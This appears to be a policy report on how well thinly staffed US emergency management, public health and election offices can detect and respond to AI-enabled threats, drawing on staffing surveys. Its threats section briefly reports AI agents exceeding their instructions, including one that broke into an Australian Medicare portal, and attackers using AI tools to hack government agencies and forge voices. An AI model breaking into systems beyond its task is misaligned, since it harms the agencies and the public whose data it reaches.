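# Capacity gaps in public agencies for monitoring and responding to AI-enabled threats

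## The agencies, the threats and the meaning of capacity

An AI-enabled threat is a harm that artificial intelligence makes easier, faster or more frequent, whether people misuse the AI or an AI system acts wrongly by itself. Most writing on such threats concerns AI companies and national governments, but local offices usually encounter a break-in on a county's computers, a fake message about where to vote or an unexplained cluster of illness before national officials do. In the United States, many of these offices have only a few staff. Emergency management agencies, public health departments and election offices are among the most exposed. How well they could cope depends on their people, skills, tools, money and legal powers.

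### What the agencies do

Emergency managers coordinate other people's work. Day to day, a county's manager updates the local emergency plan, applies for grants, trains officials and organizes rehearsals. During a flood or chemical spill, the manager gets police, firefighters, hospitals and road crews working from the same information, and asks the state for whatever the county lacks. Elected officials generally make the big decisions, and a training page from FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes the ideal manager as one who answers directly to the chief elected official. In small places the manager is often dual-hatted, meaning they also hold another job, such as fire chief.

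FEMA coordinates the federal response to disasters and pays for much of the preparation. According to its guide to the disaster declaration process, local officials first review the damage, the state then decides whether to ask for help, and the President alone decides whether to declare a disaster. States may take on a larger role. News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026) covers testimony from November in which FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, called for reform of the agency and for stronger states.

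Public health departments inspect restaurants, run vaccination clinics and log the diseases that doctors must report to them. In an outbreak, their staff interview patients, trace contacts, send samples to a state laboratory and advise the public. Counties and cities run most local departments, though in some states the state health department runs them. Their power to close a building or order someone into isolation comes mostly from state law. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency, supports them with specialist laboratories, disease data, expert advice and grants.

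Election administration is even more scattered. The United States has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, ranging from towns with a few hundred registered voters to one jurisdiction with over five million, according to EAC's *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025). The EAC, or Election Assistance Commission, is a federal body that gives election offices guidance but does not regulate them. Counties have the main responsibility in 36 states and manage more than 630,000 poll workers each election cycle, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2025). Elsewhere, cities or townships run elections. A local election office may be led by an elected clerk who also runs other county departments, an appointed director or a board, and a chief election official in each state oversees or advises them. Between elections, the office maintains voter lists, tests equipment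 and books polling places. In a crisis, it has to keep the vote going and tell people where to go.

All these agencies can turn to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises governments and the operators of essential services on computer security. That link has weakened, at least for elections. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government and the states was declining ahead of the November midterms.

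### Four kinds of threat

Sophisticated attacks on local computer systems used to require scarce experts. Deloitte, the consulting firm, argues that AI now lets more people attempt them, at greater speed. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that one person used two commercial AI products to break into nine government agencies in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker's 1,088 prompts produced 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. For a county, the equivalent would be losing its emergency dispatch system, health records or voter list.

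Election officials have already faced forged audio, video and messages. In January 2024, a robocall in the voice of President Biden urged New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary (The Star, *Pastors and secret codes*, 2024). The techniques have since spread. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, reported that the FBI had warned of this before the midterms. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, described how Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven nonexistent reporters. The same method could be used outside elections, for example to issue a false evacuation order or a false notice that the tap water is poisoned in a voice that residents recognize.

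AI could also help someone plan a biological attack or another attack meant to kill many people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* urges governments to prepare for this and describes preparation for AI-enabled terrorism as potentially crucial "in the coming months". Biological attacks are rare, so local agencies have little experience with them. The first sign would probably be sick people in a clinic, and a health department would be investigating before anyone knew the outbreak was deliberate.

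The newest threat, which has no attacker in the usual sense, comes from AI agents that sometimes go beyond their instructions. These agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into an Australian Medicare statistics portal (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government websites in unexpected ways (Huamani and Burke, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Associated Press, 2026). Cable, Chiu and colleagues then traced aggressive probing of sites belonging to the CDC and to agencies in five states, though they could not attribute all of it to one company (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). They found no case in which the agents had reached private data. Events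 like these are AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or in which someone uses AI to cause it.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) is about planning by national governments and uses a different list of threats, chosen for their severity: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. Concentration of power has no obvious counterpart among a county's duties. Forged media is minor by the paper's standard of severity but could spoil a local election.

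A local agency will often not know that AI played a part in an incident. A locked server looks the same whether or not AI helped write the malicious code, and a nurse who reports six cases of a rare pneumonia cannot tell how the culprit learned to grow the pathogen. Basic facts about these agencies, such as whether a county employs an epidemiologist, are therefore relevant to AI-enabled threats even when the people who collected them were not considering AI.

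### A forged recording on the eve of voting

A hypothetical case shows how the work of responding divides up. At 4:30 p.m. on the Monday before an election, residents across a rural county get phone calls from what sounds like the county clerk. The voice says that a burst pipe has closed two polling places and that people who vote there should come on Wednesday instead. The recording is fake, and the polls open at seven the next morning.

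The clerk's office must first detect a fake robocall, and it has no means of its own to do so. The calls go to private phones, out of public view, and The Star reported experts' warnings that voters find them harder to spot than fake pictures, which may contain a visible mistake such as an extra finger. The office therefore depends on a resident who finds the message odd and calls to ask, and on whichever deputy answers.

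The next step is verification. CISA and EAC's *Election Infrastructure Incident Response Communications Guide* (2024), the standard federal advice, recommends establishing what the office knows, how credible the information is, where it came from and how serious the effects are. The clerk can do part of this quickly, because she knows that she recorded nothing and two phone calls confirm that both polling places are dry. She cannot easily find out how many people heard the message or who sent it, and she may struggle to prove to a skeptical reporter that the voice is not hers. An AI chatbot's judgment would be poor evidence. Ahmed and other researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Phone companies and the sheriff, the state police or the FBI would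 have to trace the call, and they are unlikely to finish before the polls close.

The clerk then has to decide whether to deny the call publicly. She would want to consult the county attorney and the state election office, because a denial would also spread the rumor to people who didn't get the call. CISA and EAC suggest weighing the danger to the public, the visibility of the incident and its effect on the election. Here, the risk that voters may stay home is reason enough to respond. Some officials have prepared for this decision in advance. Carly Koppes, the clerk of Weld County, Colorado, had already talked to her county attorney, IT staff and sheriff about misuse of her likeness, according to The Durango Herald. The Brennan Center advises every election office to brief its attorney on AI threats and to practice its plan for calling in help.

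The public message starts with what crisis planners call a holding statement, a short notice that gives only confirmed facts, such as that both polling places will open at seven, and promises more information later. A recorded denial in the clerk's own voice invites people to wonder which recording is fake, so it would be better to post the notice on the official website and have the sheriff and the state's chief election official repeat it. The county emergency manager may also be able to text every resident. Poll workers need the same information, since voters will ask them. Some rural counties no longer have a local newspaper to help spread the message.

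The last step is review, in which the office writes an after-action report on the incident, its cause, the response and the changes to make before the next election. CISA and EAC recommend publishing the report. The people who write it will also be counting and certifying the vote that week.

The federal guide is for offices of every size, including those with one or two people, and it calls for an election specialist and a technical expert on each response team. In a two-person office, the clerk and her deputy would answer calls, phone polling places, brief poll workers, consult the state, draft the statement and update the website. Each task is simple enough, but they would all fall on one evening, on top of the last preparations for the vote.

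The steps are the same for other threats, but different people and organizations carry them out. In an outbreak, a doctor usually detects the disease, a state laboratory verifies it and a health officer decides how to respond. After a break-in by an AI agent, the first warning may come from the company that built the agent.

### Capability and capacity

A capability is something specific that a government must be able to do, such as verifying a suspect recording or ordering a system shut down. Capacity is how much of that capability an agency has, in people, skills, tools, money and legal powers. The invented county is able to correct a false message, but its capacity to do so is limited to two tired people. Mengesha and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed AI model, and ask which capabilities a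 given crisis would require. Their ratings assume a generally competent government, and they leave it to later audits to measure how much of each capability a real government has.

Two narrower terms matter for small agencies. Absorptive capacity, a term from research on business firms, is how much new work, knowledge, money or technology an agency can use with its existing staff and skills. A free service for checking suspect recordings is little use to an office where nobody has time to open an account and learn what the scores mean. Surge capacity is the extra people and equipment that an agency can bring in for a limited time during an emergency. Federal disaster aid is the best-known source, but it is poorly suited to the forged recording because the process begins with a review of damage, and a phone call leaves no physical damage to review. The legal definition of an emergency is broad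 enough to cover many other events, but the county would still have to send a request to the state, and the state to the President, before morning.

Capacity gaps also differ in what is missing. If nobody is free to return the resident's call, the county lacks staff. A deputy who asks a chatbot whether the recording is genuine, and believes the answer, lacks a skill. An office with no means of texting voters lacks a tool, and a clerk who cannot make a phone company block the calls lacks a legal power. Money can help with the first three through hiring, training, buying tools or joining an information sharing center, a pooled service that monitors networks and sends warnings for many governments. The fourth requires a legislature to act. *SoK* (2026), a review of how advanced AI changes the risks to critical infrastructure, similarly distinguishes workforce readiness, immature tools and unclear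 authority. It adds that such gaps do harm even before an attack, because they leave an organization more exposed to one.

### How researchers measure capacity

Surveys are the easiest evidence to gather, but it is also easy to read too much into them. In a study by Deloitte and NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, 35% of state security chiefs were "not very confident" in 2022 about how well local governments, colleges and universities could defend their computers. Deloitte reports that the figure was 63% by 2026. These officials do not work in those places, and their opinion may have changed because local defenses weakened or because they became more afraid of attackers. When surveys ask agencies about themselves, the most overstretched offices may be the least likely to reply.

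Staffing records and audits are firmer evidence because they are based on counts of posts and payments. The best of them count in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the hours of one full-time job, so a fire chief who also serves as emergency manager is not counted as a full-time emergency manager. These sources show little about what the people in those posts know how to do, and they go out of date quickly.

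Real events test an agency's staff, skills, tools and powers together, but they are few, and researchers see only those that come to light. Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, learned about the June break-in from an email OpenAI sent nearly twelve weeks later.

Rehearsals fill some of the gap. In December 2023, Arizona's secretary of state and the Brennan Center, with two other organizations, ran a two-day tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented emergency. The scenario included an audio deepfake and an attempt to steal county passwords with AI-written messages. Participants in such exercises have set aside time and expect trouble, conditions a county office does not have the day before an election. Scenario studies do not involve officials and rely on the raters' judgment. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities but rated only 13, each at most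 twice, and they present the results as illustrations.

Trials of AI tools can measure precisely how often a detector is right or how much time an assistant saves. But the test recordings may be cleaner than a voicemail played over a bad phone line, and forgers will have moved on to newer software by the time an agency buys the product.

Laws and official plans show who has a duty, but seldom whether they could carry it out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares how governments handle AI risk. Its scoring criteria include whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have agreed how to coordinate, and whether they have held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. The assessors check official websites, exercise reports and incident notices. A government could meet the first criterion with a plan that assigns the work to an office with too few staff to do it.

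## Surveys of emergency management agencies

Until 2025 nobody had national figures on the staff of local emergency management agencies, or even a complete list of the agencies. FEMA asked Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research center, to collect this information, according to Inside Climate News' *As Trump Shrinks FEMA*. Argonne's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study*, published in July 2025, is the most detailed account of these agencies.

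### How Argonne ran its survey

Argonne invited every local agency it could find instead of drawing a sample. State directors supplied contact lists, and the researchers filled the gaps by searching online. They emailed the survey to whoever does the emergency manager's job, whatever that person's title, in each of 7,164 counties, municipalities and multi-jurisdiction regions. Between August 13, 2024 and March 7, 2025, 1,689 of them (23.6%) replied, though the appendix tables count 1,674 completed surveys. In the state survey, 37 of 51 directors (73%) replied, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Argonne also interviewed representatives of four of the five US territories and held 19 online discussions with small groups of local managers to hear the reasoning behind the survey results. Respondents could skip any question, and nobody checked their answers.

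Response rates varied widely by state. Four of Mississippi's 81 agencies and 19 of Vermont's 244 answered, compared with 35 of West Virginia's 57. Pennsylvania, where the researchers found 1,624 agencies, provided one in five of all local responses, so its small municipalities heavily influence the national percentages.

The results in *EM Capacity Study* (2025) include no tribal nations. Argonne sent a separate survey to the 574 federally recognized tribes in January 2025 and planned to add their results by the end of the year. *Tornadoes* (2025), an audit by GAO, the watchdog agency that reports to Congress, gives a revised date of January 2026. GAO was still waiting for the results in February 2026, and in August 2026 the International Association of Emergency Managers (IAEM) still offered the July 2025 version of the study for download. The gap matters because tribes cannot apply directly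 for the Emergency Management Performance Grant (EMPG), the main federal grant for emergency managers' salaries. They depend on states to pass the money on, and GAO found that 17 states passed none to tribes between 2014 and 2023.

### A staff of one or none

Of the local agencies that answered, 57% have one permanent full-time equivalent or less. This includes 22% with no permanent staff, 5% with only a part-time post and 29% with exactly one full-time post. Only 9% have more than five. The median of one is more useful than the mean of 3.1, which a few implausible answers inflate. For example, one jurisdiction of under 50,000 people reported 194 permanent emergency management staff, probably because it counted firefighters or other county workers.

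Population matters more than anything else Argonne measured.

| Population served | Response rate | No permanent staff | One FTE or less | Director has other official duties | Access to AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50,000 | 19.8% | 32% | 73% | 63% | 20% |
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 38.3% | 3% | 26% | 43% | 34% |
| Over 500,000 | 40.8% | 0% | 2% | 29% | 52% |

Staffing also varies by type of government. About 73% of municipalities have one FTE or less and 41% have no emergency staff, compared with 42% and 5% of counties. A town with none is therefore usually in a county that has some, so the headline percentage overstates how much of the country lacks emergency staff. But municipal respondents estimated that their own agencies did about two-thirds of the emergency management work in their towns, and only 8% said that the county did the largest share.

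The percentages also count agencies, not residents, and most Americans do not live in the smallest jurisdictions. The 15 members of Big City Emergency Managers, an association that helped with the study, alone cover more than 20% of the national population.

### How far the missing answers could shift the result

Argonne is too generous in considering its local data representative because it invited every agency and received a good number of answers in every category. About 963 of the 1,689 respondents (57%) have one FTE or less, but another 5,475 agencies did not reply. If all the nonrespondents have more staff than that, the national share of agencies with one FTE or less is 13% (963 of 7,164). If none of them do, it is 90%. The responses alone do not rule out any figure in between.

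Neither extreme is believable, because something is known about the agencies that did not respond. Small jurisdictions responded about half as often as larger ones and have the fewest staff, so the respondents as a group are better staffed than agencies nationwide. Argonne did not publish a corrected figure, but its response rates allow a rough estimate. They imply that about 5,700 of the 7,164 agencies serve fewer than 50,000 people, about 1,300 serve between 50,000 and 500,000, and about 150 serve more. If the respondents are typical of their size group, 63% of all agencies have one FTE or less. Repeating the calculation by type of government (county, municipality or region) gives 60%. Both calculations raise the share with no permanent staff from 22% to about 26%, or nearly 1,900 agencies.

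This correction assumes that small agencies that did not answer the survey resemble those that did. The true share could be higher if exhausted managers were the least likely to reply, or lower if part-time directors were especially keen to describe their difficulties to a federal laboratory. But the national share would fall below half only if the second bias were large, with no more than about 53% of the non-responding small agencies having one FTE or less, compared with 73% of those that replied.

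State directors provide a partial check, since they deal with all the local agencies in their states, including those that did not answer the emails. Many told Argonne that local managers worked part-time, were volunteers or held another post as well, and that this kept them from making full use of the training and planning help that states offer. ProPublica heard from more than 40 current and former emergency managers in 11 states, and their most pressing request was for more staff. One North Carolina director had ten employees, although an internal study had recommended more than 20. These managers were not a random sample either, so their accounts cannot be used to estimate a percentage. Still, all of this evidence indicates thin staffing. A majority of the listed agencies very probably have one permanent employee or none, and 60% is a better estimate than either end of the range.

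### The director's job

About one in seven local emergency management directors is a volunteer. The share is 28% in municipalities and more than half in agencies with no permanent staff. Even more directors, 56%, hold other official duties, most often in small places. About a third of agencies have formal responsibilities outside emergency management, such as running the 911 center or the county's radio system. The director in Saluda County, South Carolina, told ProPublica that his team of six is responsible for the county's IT department and a spay and neuter program.

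Just over half of the directors Argonne surveyed have worked in emergency management for more than ten years, and many came from fire departments, ambulance services or the police. That background suits a flood or a chemical spill. It is less clear that it prepares them to judge whether a recording is genuine, and Argonne did not test anyone's skills. Many small offices could also lose what they know when one person retires. In jurisdictions of under 50,000 people, 35% of directors are 60 or older. Several directors who took over an empty post described starting with almost no records, including one who inherited little more than a group email list.

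Directors of local agencies estimated that, over the previous 12 months, staff spent 30% of their time preparing to respond to emergencies and 12% preparing for recovery. Administration took 21%, responding to emergencies 15%, reducing future damage 11% and recovery 8%. The estimates don't measure whether staff had time to spare.

Local taxes provide regular funding for 78% of agencies, federal grants passed through the state for 42%, and state or territorial grants for 39%. EMPG reaches 87% of counties but far fewer municipalities. When Argonne asked directors to choose their three most serious challenges, 62% chose lack of funding and 59% insufficient staff. Because directors could choose only three, a low percentage does not mean that a problem is rare. Only 4% chose burnout, for example, but it came up repeatedly in written comments.

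Agencies with more permanent staff receive more federal money, but the researchers could not tell whether staff bring in grants, grants pay for staff, or both. Directors' comments at least partly support the first explanation. Some had stopped applying for grants because the paperwork took more effort than the money was worth. One described low absorptive capacity, writing, "We can't easily absorb the workload that comes along with the new initiatives". Asked how they would use an extra $100,000 a year, more than two-thirds of those who answered said they would spend it on staff, though some pointed out that it would not cover a full salary and benefits.

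In May 2025, two months after Argonne's survey closed, federal officials delayed the grants that help pay local and state emergency managers, ProPublica reported. The survey's financial answers therefore don't reflect the delay, and its figures don't include any posts that agencies have lost since then.

### Unclear roles and the case for independence

Twenty-seven percent of directors named confusion about what emergency management is as one of their three biggest challenges. This confusion affects what work their offices are given. One manager recalled a mayor making the office responsible for snow removal, and others had been assigned homelessness, the opioid crisis or cybersecurity. Emergency managers get a reputation for solving problems, so they are given problems that no one else is responsible for. They could easily be assigned a new kind of threat in the same way, such as an AI agent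 breaking into a county database.

Emergency managers also have little power to make other departments cooperate. One participant told Argonne that they have "responsibility for everything and authority over nothing." Most jurisdictions (84%) have an ordinance or similar document that establishes the agency, but that document need not give the director control of a budget or of other departments' staff. In some places, a manager who normally reports to the fire chief reports directly to the county executive during a declared emergency.

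About 63% of local agencies are independent, and the others belong to a larger department, most often a fire department. Directors inside fire and sheriff's departments complained that the parent department's needs came first, and one said that the fire department had treated the emergency management budget as a slush fund. In a statistical model, five characteristics predicted a better self-rating of how well an agency met its community's needs: being independent, having no duties outside emergency management, spending more time preparing for recovery, having a director with over 20 years' experience, and not naming staff numbers as a main challenge.

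This is weak evidence that independence makes agencies better. The outcome is the director's own opinion of the agency, and some of the other results suggest that this opinion partly reflects expectations. Volunteer directors rated their agencies higher than paid ones did, and agencies serving under 50,000 people rated themselves higher than those serving over 500,000, despite having far fewer staff. Several participants explained that residents who know little about emergency management are easy to satisfy. The model also started with more than 30 candidate characteristics and kept the statistically significant ones, which can pick up chance associations. Communities that value emergency management may also be the ones that give it a separate office, in which case independence results from their support. The directors' complaints about parent departments are specific enough to make some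 real effect plausible, but its size is unknown, and moving a one-person office out of the fire department would not by itself add staff.

### What state directors report

State agencies are much larger. The 37 that responded to Argonne's survey have a median of 73 permanent staff, ranging from 12 to 245. Even so, 73% of their directors named insufficient staff among their main challenges. Nonresponse matters less here, because the share across all 51 agencies would be between 53% and 80% however the other 14 had answered. Those 14 are not a random group, though. They include several in the South that had recently suffered fires, hurricanes or tropical storms, and their directors were presumably too busy to respond.

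Survey results can easily be wrong when respondents misread a question. When state directors were asked how many staff they needed, the average answer was 90, barely more than the average of 87 they already had. But some directors had given a very small number or zero, apparently because they thought the question was how many *more* people they needed. Treating those answers as requests for additional staff raises the average to 110.

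The more recent *Key Insights* (2026), from the National Emergency Management Association (NEMA), which represents state directors, reports 8,613 state positions in emergency management and homeland security, of which 1,245, or one in seven, are vacant. The average of 168 positions per agency is about double that in Argonne's survey, but the two aren't directly comparable because NEMA's includes homeland security jobs. Comparing states is also difficult because they organize emergency management differently. Some place it under the military department, others under public safety or the governor, and some give the same agency responsibility for cybersecurity, according to *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management*, a guide for Congress by Stienstra, Horn and colleagues (2026). They wrote the guide because Congress is considering bills that would give states more of the work. The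 president's FEMA Review Council also recommended a larger role for states in May 2026, and FEMA has reported staff shortages of its own.

Deloitte (2025) and NEMA surveyed the same officials for their *National Risk Study* between October 2024 and March 2025. They received 42 responses from 55 state and territorial agencies and conducted about a dozen interviews. The two surveys overlapped in time and largely in respondents, so their findings agree partly because the same directors answered both. Funding was again the top concern, and 81% reported that budgets and a competitive job market made it hard to recruit or keep staff. Only a quarter of agencies said people hired in the past five years had the skills the job needs.

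Deloitte reports that directors spend 5% of their time on mitigation, meaning work to reduce future damage, and would like to spend 44%, but these figures probably show the share of directors who named mitigation as their main activity, or as the one they would prefer. The percentages in Deloitte's chart all correspond to whole numbers of the 41 directors who answered (5% is two directors and 44% is eighteen), and each set of counts adds up to 41. Argonne's state respondents put the time currently spent on mitigation at 14%.

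### AI as a tool, and AI as a threat

Both surveys treated AI as a tool an agency might use. Among local agencies, 11% told Argonne that they had their own AI tools, and another 12% could get them from elsewhere, such as the state or a neighboring agency. Another 37% had no access, and 22% did not know whether they had any. At the state level, 58% had access, though mostly through someone else, and only 11% had AI tools in-house.

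Agencies with access to AI tools do not necessarily use them. In Deloitte's survey, 79% of state directors named AI as a technology that could help them but was not in active use, more than named any other technology. One director said "we're still trying to figure out how to even use AI" and explained that the state legislature had not yet settled the rules. Local agencies face more basic obstacles. Lack of money to buy technology held back 82% of them, and 56% lacked staff with the expertise or training to use it. One manager still had dial-up internet in parts of the county. All these answers date from March 2025 or earlier, and some agencies will have adopted AI since. Managers may also have been using commercial chatbots, or be using them now, without thinking of them as an agency resource.

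Neither survey asked how ready an agency is for a forged evacuation order, an AI-assisted break-in or an AI agent acting on its own. A third, more recent survey by IAEM-USA and NEMA (2026) covers 51 states and territories and more than 400 local agencies, but it is about how they spent their EMPG money. These surveys therefore offer only indirect evidence on AI-enabled threats.

Of the hazards surveyed, cyberattacks are the closest to AI-enabled threats. In Deloitte's survey, 92% of state directors reported a cyberattack in their state or territory in the previous five years, and 31% placed cyberattacks among their top three concerns. Directors were less confident of protecting their communities against cyberattacks than against floods or high winds. The question did not distinguish attacks that involved AI, but the responses show that, even before the AI-related incidents of 2026, the officials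 who coordinate disaster response felt least prepared for the one leading threat that was not a natural hazard.

Argonne's survey found that 92% of local agencies have access to a public warning system, which can send alerts to residents' phones, and 96% can use social media accounts. Among agencies in jurisdictions of under 50,000 people, 85% have access to a warning system. Most emergency managers therefore have a way to correct a forged evacuation order once somebody has established that it is forged, but they may not have anyone to operate the system at the time. Directors in one-person offices described being on call around the clock, with no backup if they were ill or away. One territorial director said that staff shortages limited the territory's warning capability to the hours between eight and five.

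## Surveys of public health departments

An attacker might use AI to choose a pathogen, obtain it or learn how to grow it, but the local health department would see only the resulting patients. It would look for them with the same staff, laboratories and reporting rules it uses for measles or food poisoning, so ordinary surveys of health departments are also relevant to this threat.

### How an outbreak comes to light

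Health departments learn of most outbreaks through case reports. A doctor suspects a rare infection and sends a sample to a laboratory, and state law requires the doctor, the laboratory or both to report certain diseases to the health department. Staff compare the number of reports with what they would expect for the place and season. If the number is higher, they interview the patients, look for a meal, building or event that links them, and ask nearby clinics about similar cases. A delay at any step holds up the later ones, for example if the doctor doesn't order the right test or the one nurse who reads the reports is running a vaccination clinic that day.

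Hospital laboratories identify common germs and send unusual ones to the state's public health laboratory, but state laboratories cannot run every test either. *Underfunded and Under Strain*, published in September 2026 by the public health advocacy group Trust for America's Health, includes an interview with Mississippi's health officer, Daniel Edney. He said his state cannot do Biosafety Level 4 testing, which the most dangerous viruses require. States see too few such samples to sustain a laboratory for them, so they depend on CDC.

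Wastewater monitoring can give an earlier warning, because infected people shed traces of a pathogen into the sewers before they see a doctor, or without ever seeing one. Garofalini, Perkins and colleagues (2026) found in *2024 Preparedness Profile Study* that 42% of local health departments take part in wastewater monitoring, most often with the state in charge, and that 21% serve areas with no monitoring. Another 12% did not know. Most programs also test for a short list of known pathogens and would miss any pathogen not on the list.

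Genetic sequencing, which reads a pathogen's genome, can show whether patients in different towns caught the same strain. It can also identify new or altered strains that standard laboratory tests may miss because they detect known stretches of genetic code. But sequencing requires a sample from a patient, so it too depends on an alert doctor.

### Recognizing a deliberate release

Investigators would suspect an attack if the disease did not occur naturally in the region, if the patients had all fallen ill within a day or two of the same event, or if clusters appeared in distant cities with no travel between them. None of these signs is proof, because natural outbreaks can also be unusual. Investigators need to know the disease's usual pattern well enough to notice a departure from it, and they have to be willing to call the police on a suspicion.

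The health and criminal investigations then have to run together. Health staff want quick answers, and patients talk to them more freely if they trust that the conversation is private. Detectives need evidence that courts will accept, including a record of everyone who handled each sample. The two groups have to agree who interviews whom and who keeps the samples, which is easier if they have practiced together.

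Garofalini's team surveyed local health departments for the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO), which represents them. Of the departments that considered each threat relevant to them, 59% said they were completely prepared for a small infectious disease outbreak, and 15% said the same of terrorist threats. Over the previous year, 94% had done some work on infectious disease, while 52% had done nothing on terrorist threats and only 10% had held a drill or exercise on them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events, a category that includes accidents, 24% had held an exercise and 32% had done nothing.

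About 85% of health departments described their relationship with local public safety agencies as good or excellent, and 89% said so of local emergency management, although their partner there is often a single person. Only 22% said so of intelligence or security agencies, and a quarter had no partnership with them. A small department that suspected an attack would most likely contact the sheriff first and rely on the sheriff to bring in the FBI.

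All these answers are self-ratings, and 57% of departments also called themselves completely prepared for a pandemic, which seems too high so soon after COVID-19. The differences between the ratings are more informative than the ratings themselves. Departments that rated themselves highly on outbreaks did not do so on terrorism.

### Who runs the surveys and who answers them

Public health has many more surveys than emergency management. The largest is the Public Health Workforce Interests and Needs Survey (PH WINS), which the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, runs with the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO). It surveys individual employees, not agencies. The de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026) is a shorter follow-up survey of some of the same people, meant to find out what had changed after the federal cuts of 2025.

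NACCHO surveys local health departments, with one official answering for each. Its broadest study is the *2022 National Profile of Local Health Departments*, and its shorter surveys cover preparedness, data systems and recent changes in staff and budgets. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) counts the states' epidemiologists, the specialists who track and investigate disease, in its *2024 Epidemiology Capacity Assessment Executive Summary*. ASTHO surveys whole state agencies and published the survey's answers about AI first, in *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026).

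| Survey | Who answered | When | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH WINS 2024 | State and local employees | September 2024 to January 2025 | 56,595 (37%) |
| PH WINS Pulse Check | Employees who had answered PH WINS 2024 | March 2026 | 4,827 (36%) |
| NACCHO National Profile | Local departments | June to September 2022 | 942 (38%) |
| NACCHO data systems survey | Local departments | January to February 2024 | 43% of 1,200 |
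| NACCHO Forces of Change | Local departments | March to June 2024 | 667 (56%) |
| NACCHO preparedness survey | Local departments | October to December 2024 | 486 (41%) |
| CSTE capacity assessment | State and territorial epidemiologists | January to April 2024 | 59 (100%) |
| ASTHO Profile, AI questions | State and territorial agencies | 2025 edition | 32 to 44, depending on the question |

Small departments are the least likely to respond to NACCHO's survey. In 2022, a third of those serving fewer than 25,000 people took part, compared with 56% of those serving a million or more. NACCHO corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented size groups, which Argonne did not do with its emergency management data. The busiest departments of each size may still be missing from NACCHO's data.

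The surveys also count different things. NACCHO percentages are shares of departments, so they mostly describe small ones. According to the National Profile, 62% of local departments serve fewer than 50,000 people, but together they cover only 9% of the population. PH WINS percentages are shares of employees, so a city department with 700 staff can affect them a hundred times as much as one with seven.

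Only the CSTE survey received responses from every department it contacted, so nonresponse is not a concern. However, it counts epidemiologists who work for states, not those who work for counties and cities.

### A workforce that grew and then began to shrink

Baltimore's health department has more than 700 employees, its commissioner, Michelle Taylor, told Trust for America's Health. But 535 of the 1,178 local departments in PH WINS 2024 have fewer than 25 staff or serve fewer than 25,000 people. Garofalini and colleagues found that only 19% of departments serving fewer than 50,000 people have a coordinator who works only on preparedness, compared with 85% of those serving at least 500,000. In 45% of the small departments, the coordinator spends less than a quarter of the working week on preparedness.

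Preparedness coordinators are also less experienced than they were. In 2024, 51% of departments had a coordinator with more than five years in preparedness work, down from two-thirds in 2015. Nurses are involved in emergency preparedness at more than seven in ten departments, according to NACCHO (2025), but many of them also give vaccinations and see patients. Just under half of departments sponsor a unit of the Medical Reserve Corps, whose volunteers can provide extra help in an emergency. Departments without a unit most often cite a shortage of staff to manage one.

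Emergency money paid for many new public health jobs during the pandemic. NACCHO calculated that the local workforce grew by 20% in full-time equivalents between 2019 and 2022, but judged the gains temporary. CSTE found that the number of epidemiologists in state health departments rose from 4,135 in 2021 to 5,706 in early 2024. Meanwhile, the share of local departments reporting job losses from layoffs or attrition rose from 14% in 2021 to 19% in 2023, and among large departments it was nearly 40%. CSTE's respondents expected to lose about 1,020 epidemiologists, nearly a fifth of the total, when the pandemic money ran out. The latest full staff counts, from 2022 for local departments and early 2024 for state epidemiologists, are therefore probably close to the peak.

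Even at that peak, state epidemiologists told CSTE that they needed 2,537 more colleagues, an increase of 44%. The largest need was in infectious disease, with 1,019 posts. Seven states had fewer than one epidemiologist per 100,000 people, against 1.7 nationally. The Big Cities Health Coalition (2024) surveyed 35 large city departments that year, which reported needing 755 more epidemiologists, an increase of 41%. The agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it seems, because in both, the people estimating the need run the teams that would grow. CSTE also calculates that filling every vacant post would increase the filled workforce by 37%. If so, most of the shortfall consists of existing vacancies, and the problem is more to find people, or the money to pay them, than to show that the jobs are necessary.

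CSTE found that inflation-adjusted pay fell between 2021 and 2024 for every grade of epidemiologist except the middle one, which gained less than 2%.

### Who plans to leave

In PH WINS 2024, three-quarters of employees intended to stay at their agency for the next year. The Pulse Check came after a year of federal layoffs and canceled grants, and 35% of its respondents said their burnout had worsened since 2024, while 41% said their unit's budget had worsened. The share planning to leave within a year was still about one in four, but the share of employees aged 61 and over who planned to retire within the year rose from 11% to 23%. Job instability was a top reason for 22% of those planning to leave, double the earlier figure.

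The steady total may hide some losses, because the foundation sent the Pulse Check only to people who had answered in 2024, and those who had since left were presumably harder to reach. Since 37% of eligible employees answered the first survey and 36% of those invited answered the second, the second survey's respondents make up roughly 13% of the employees eligible for the first. They may be the employees who care most about their agencies.

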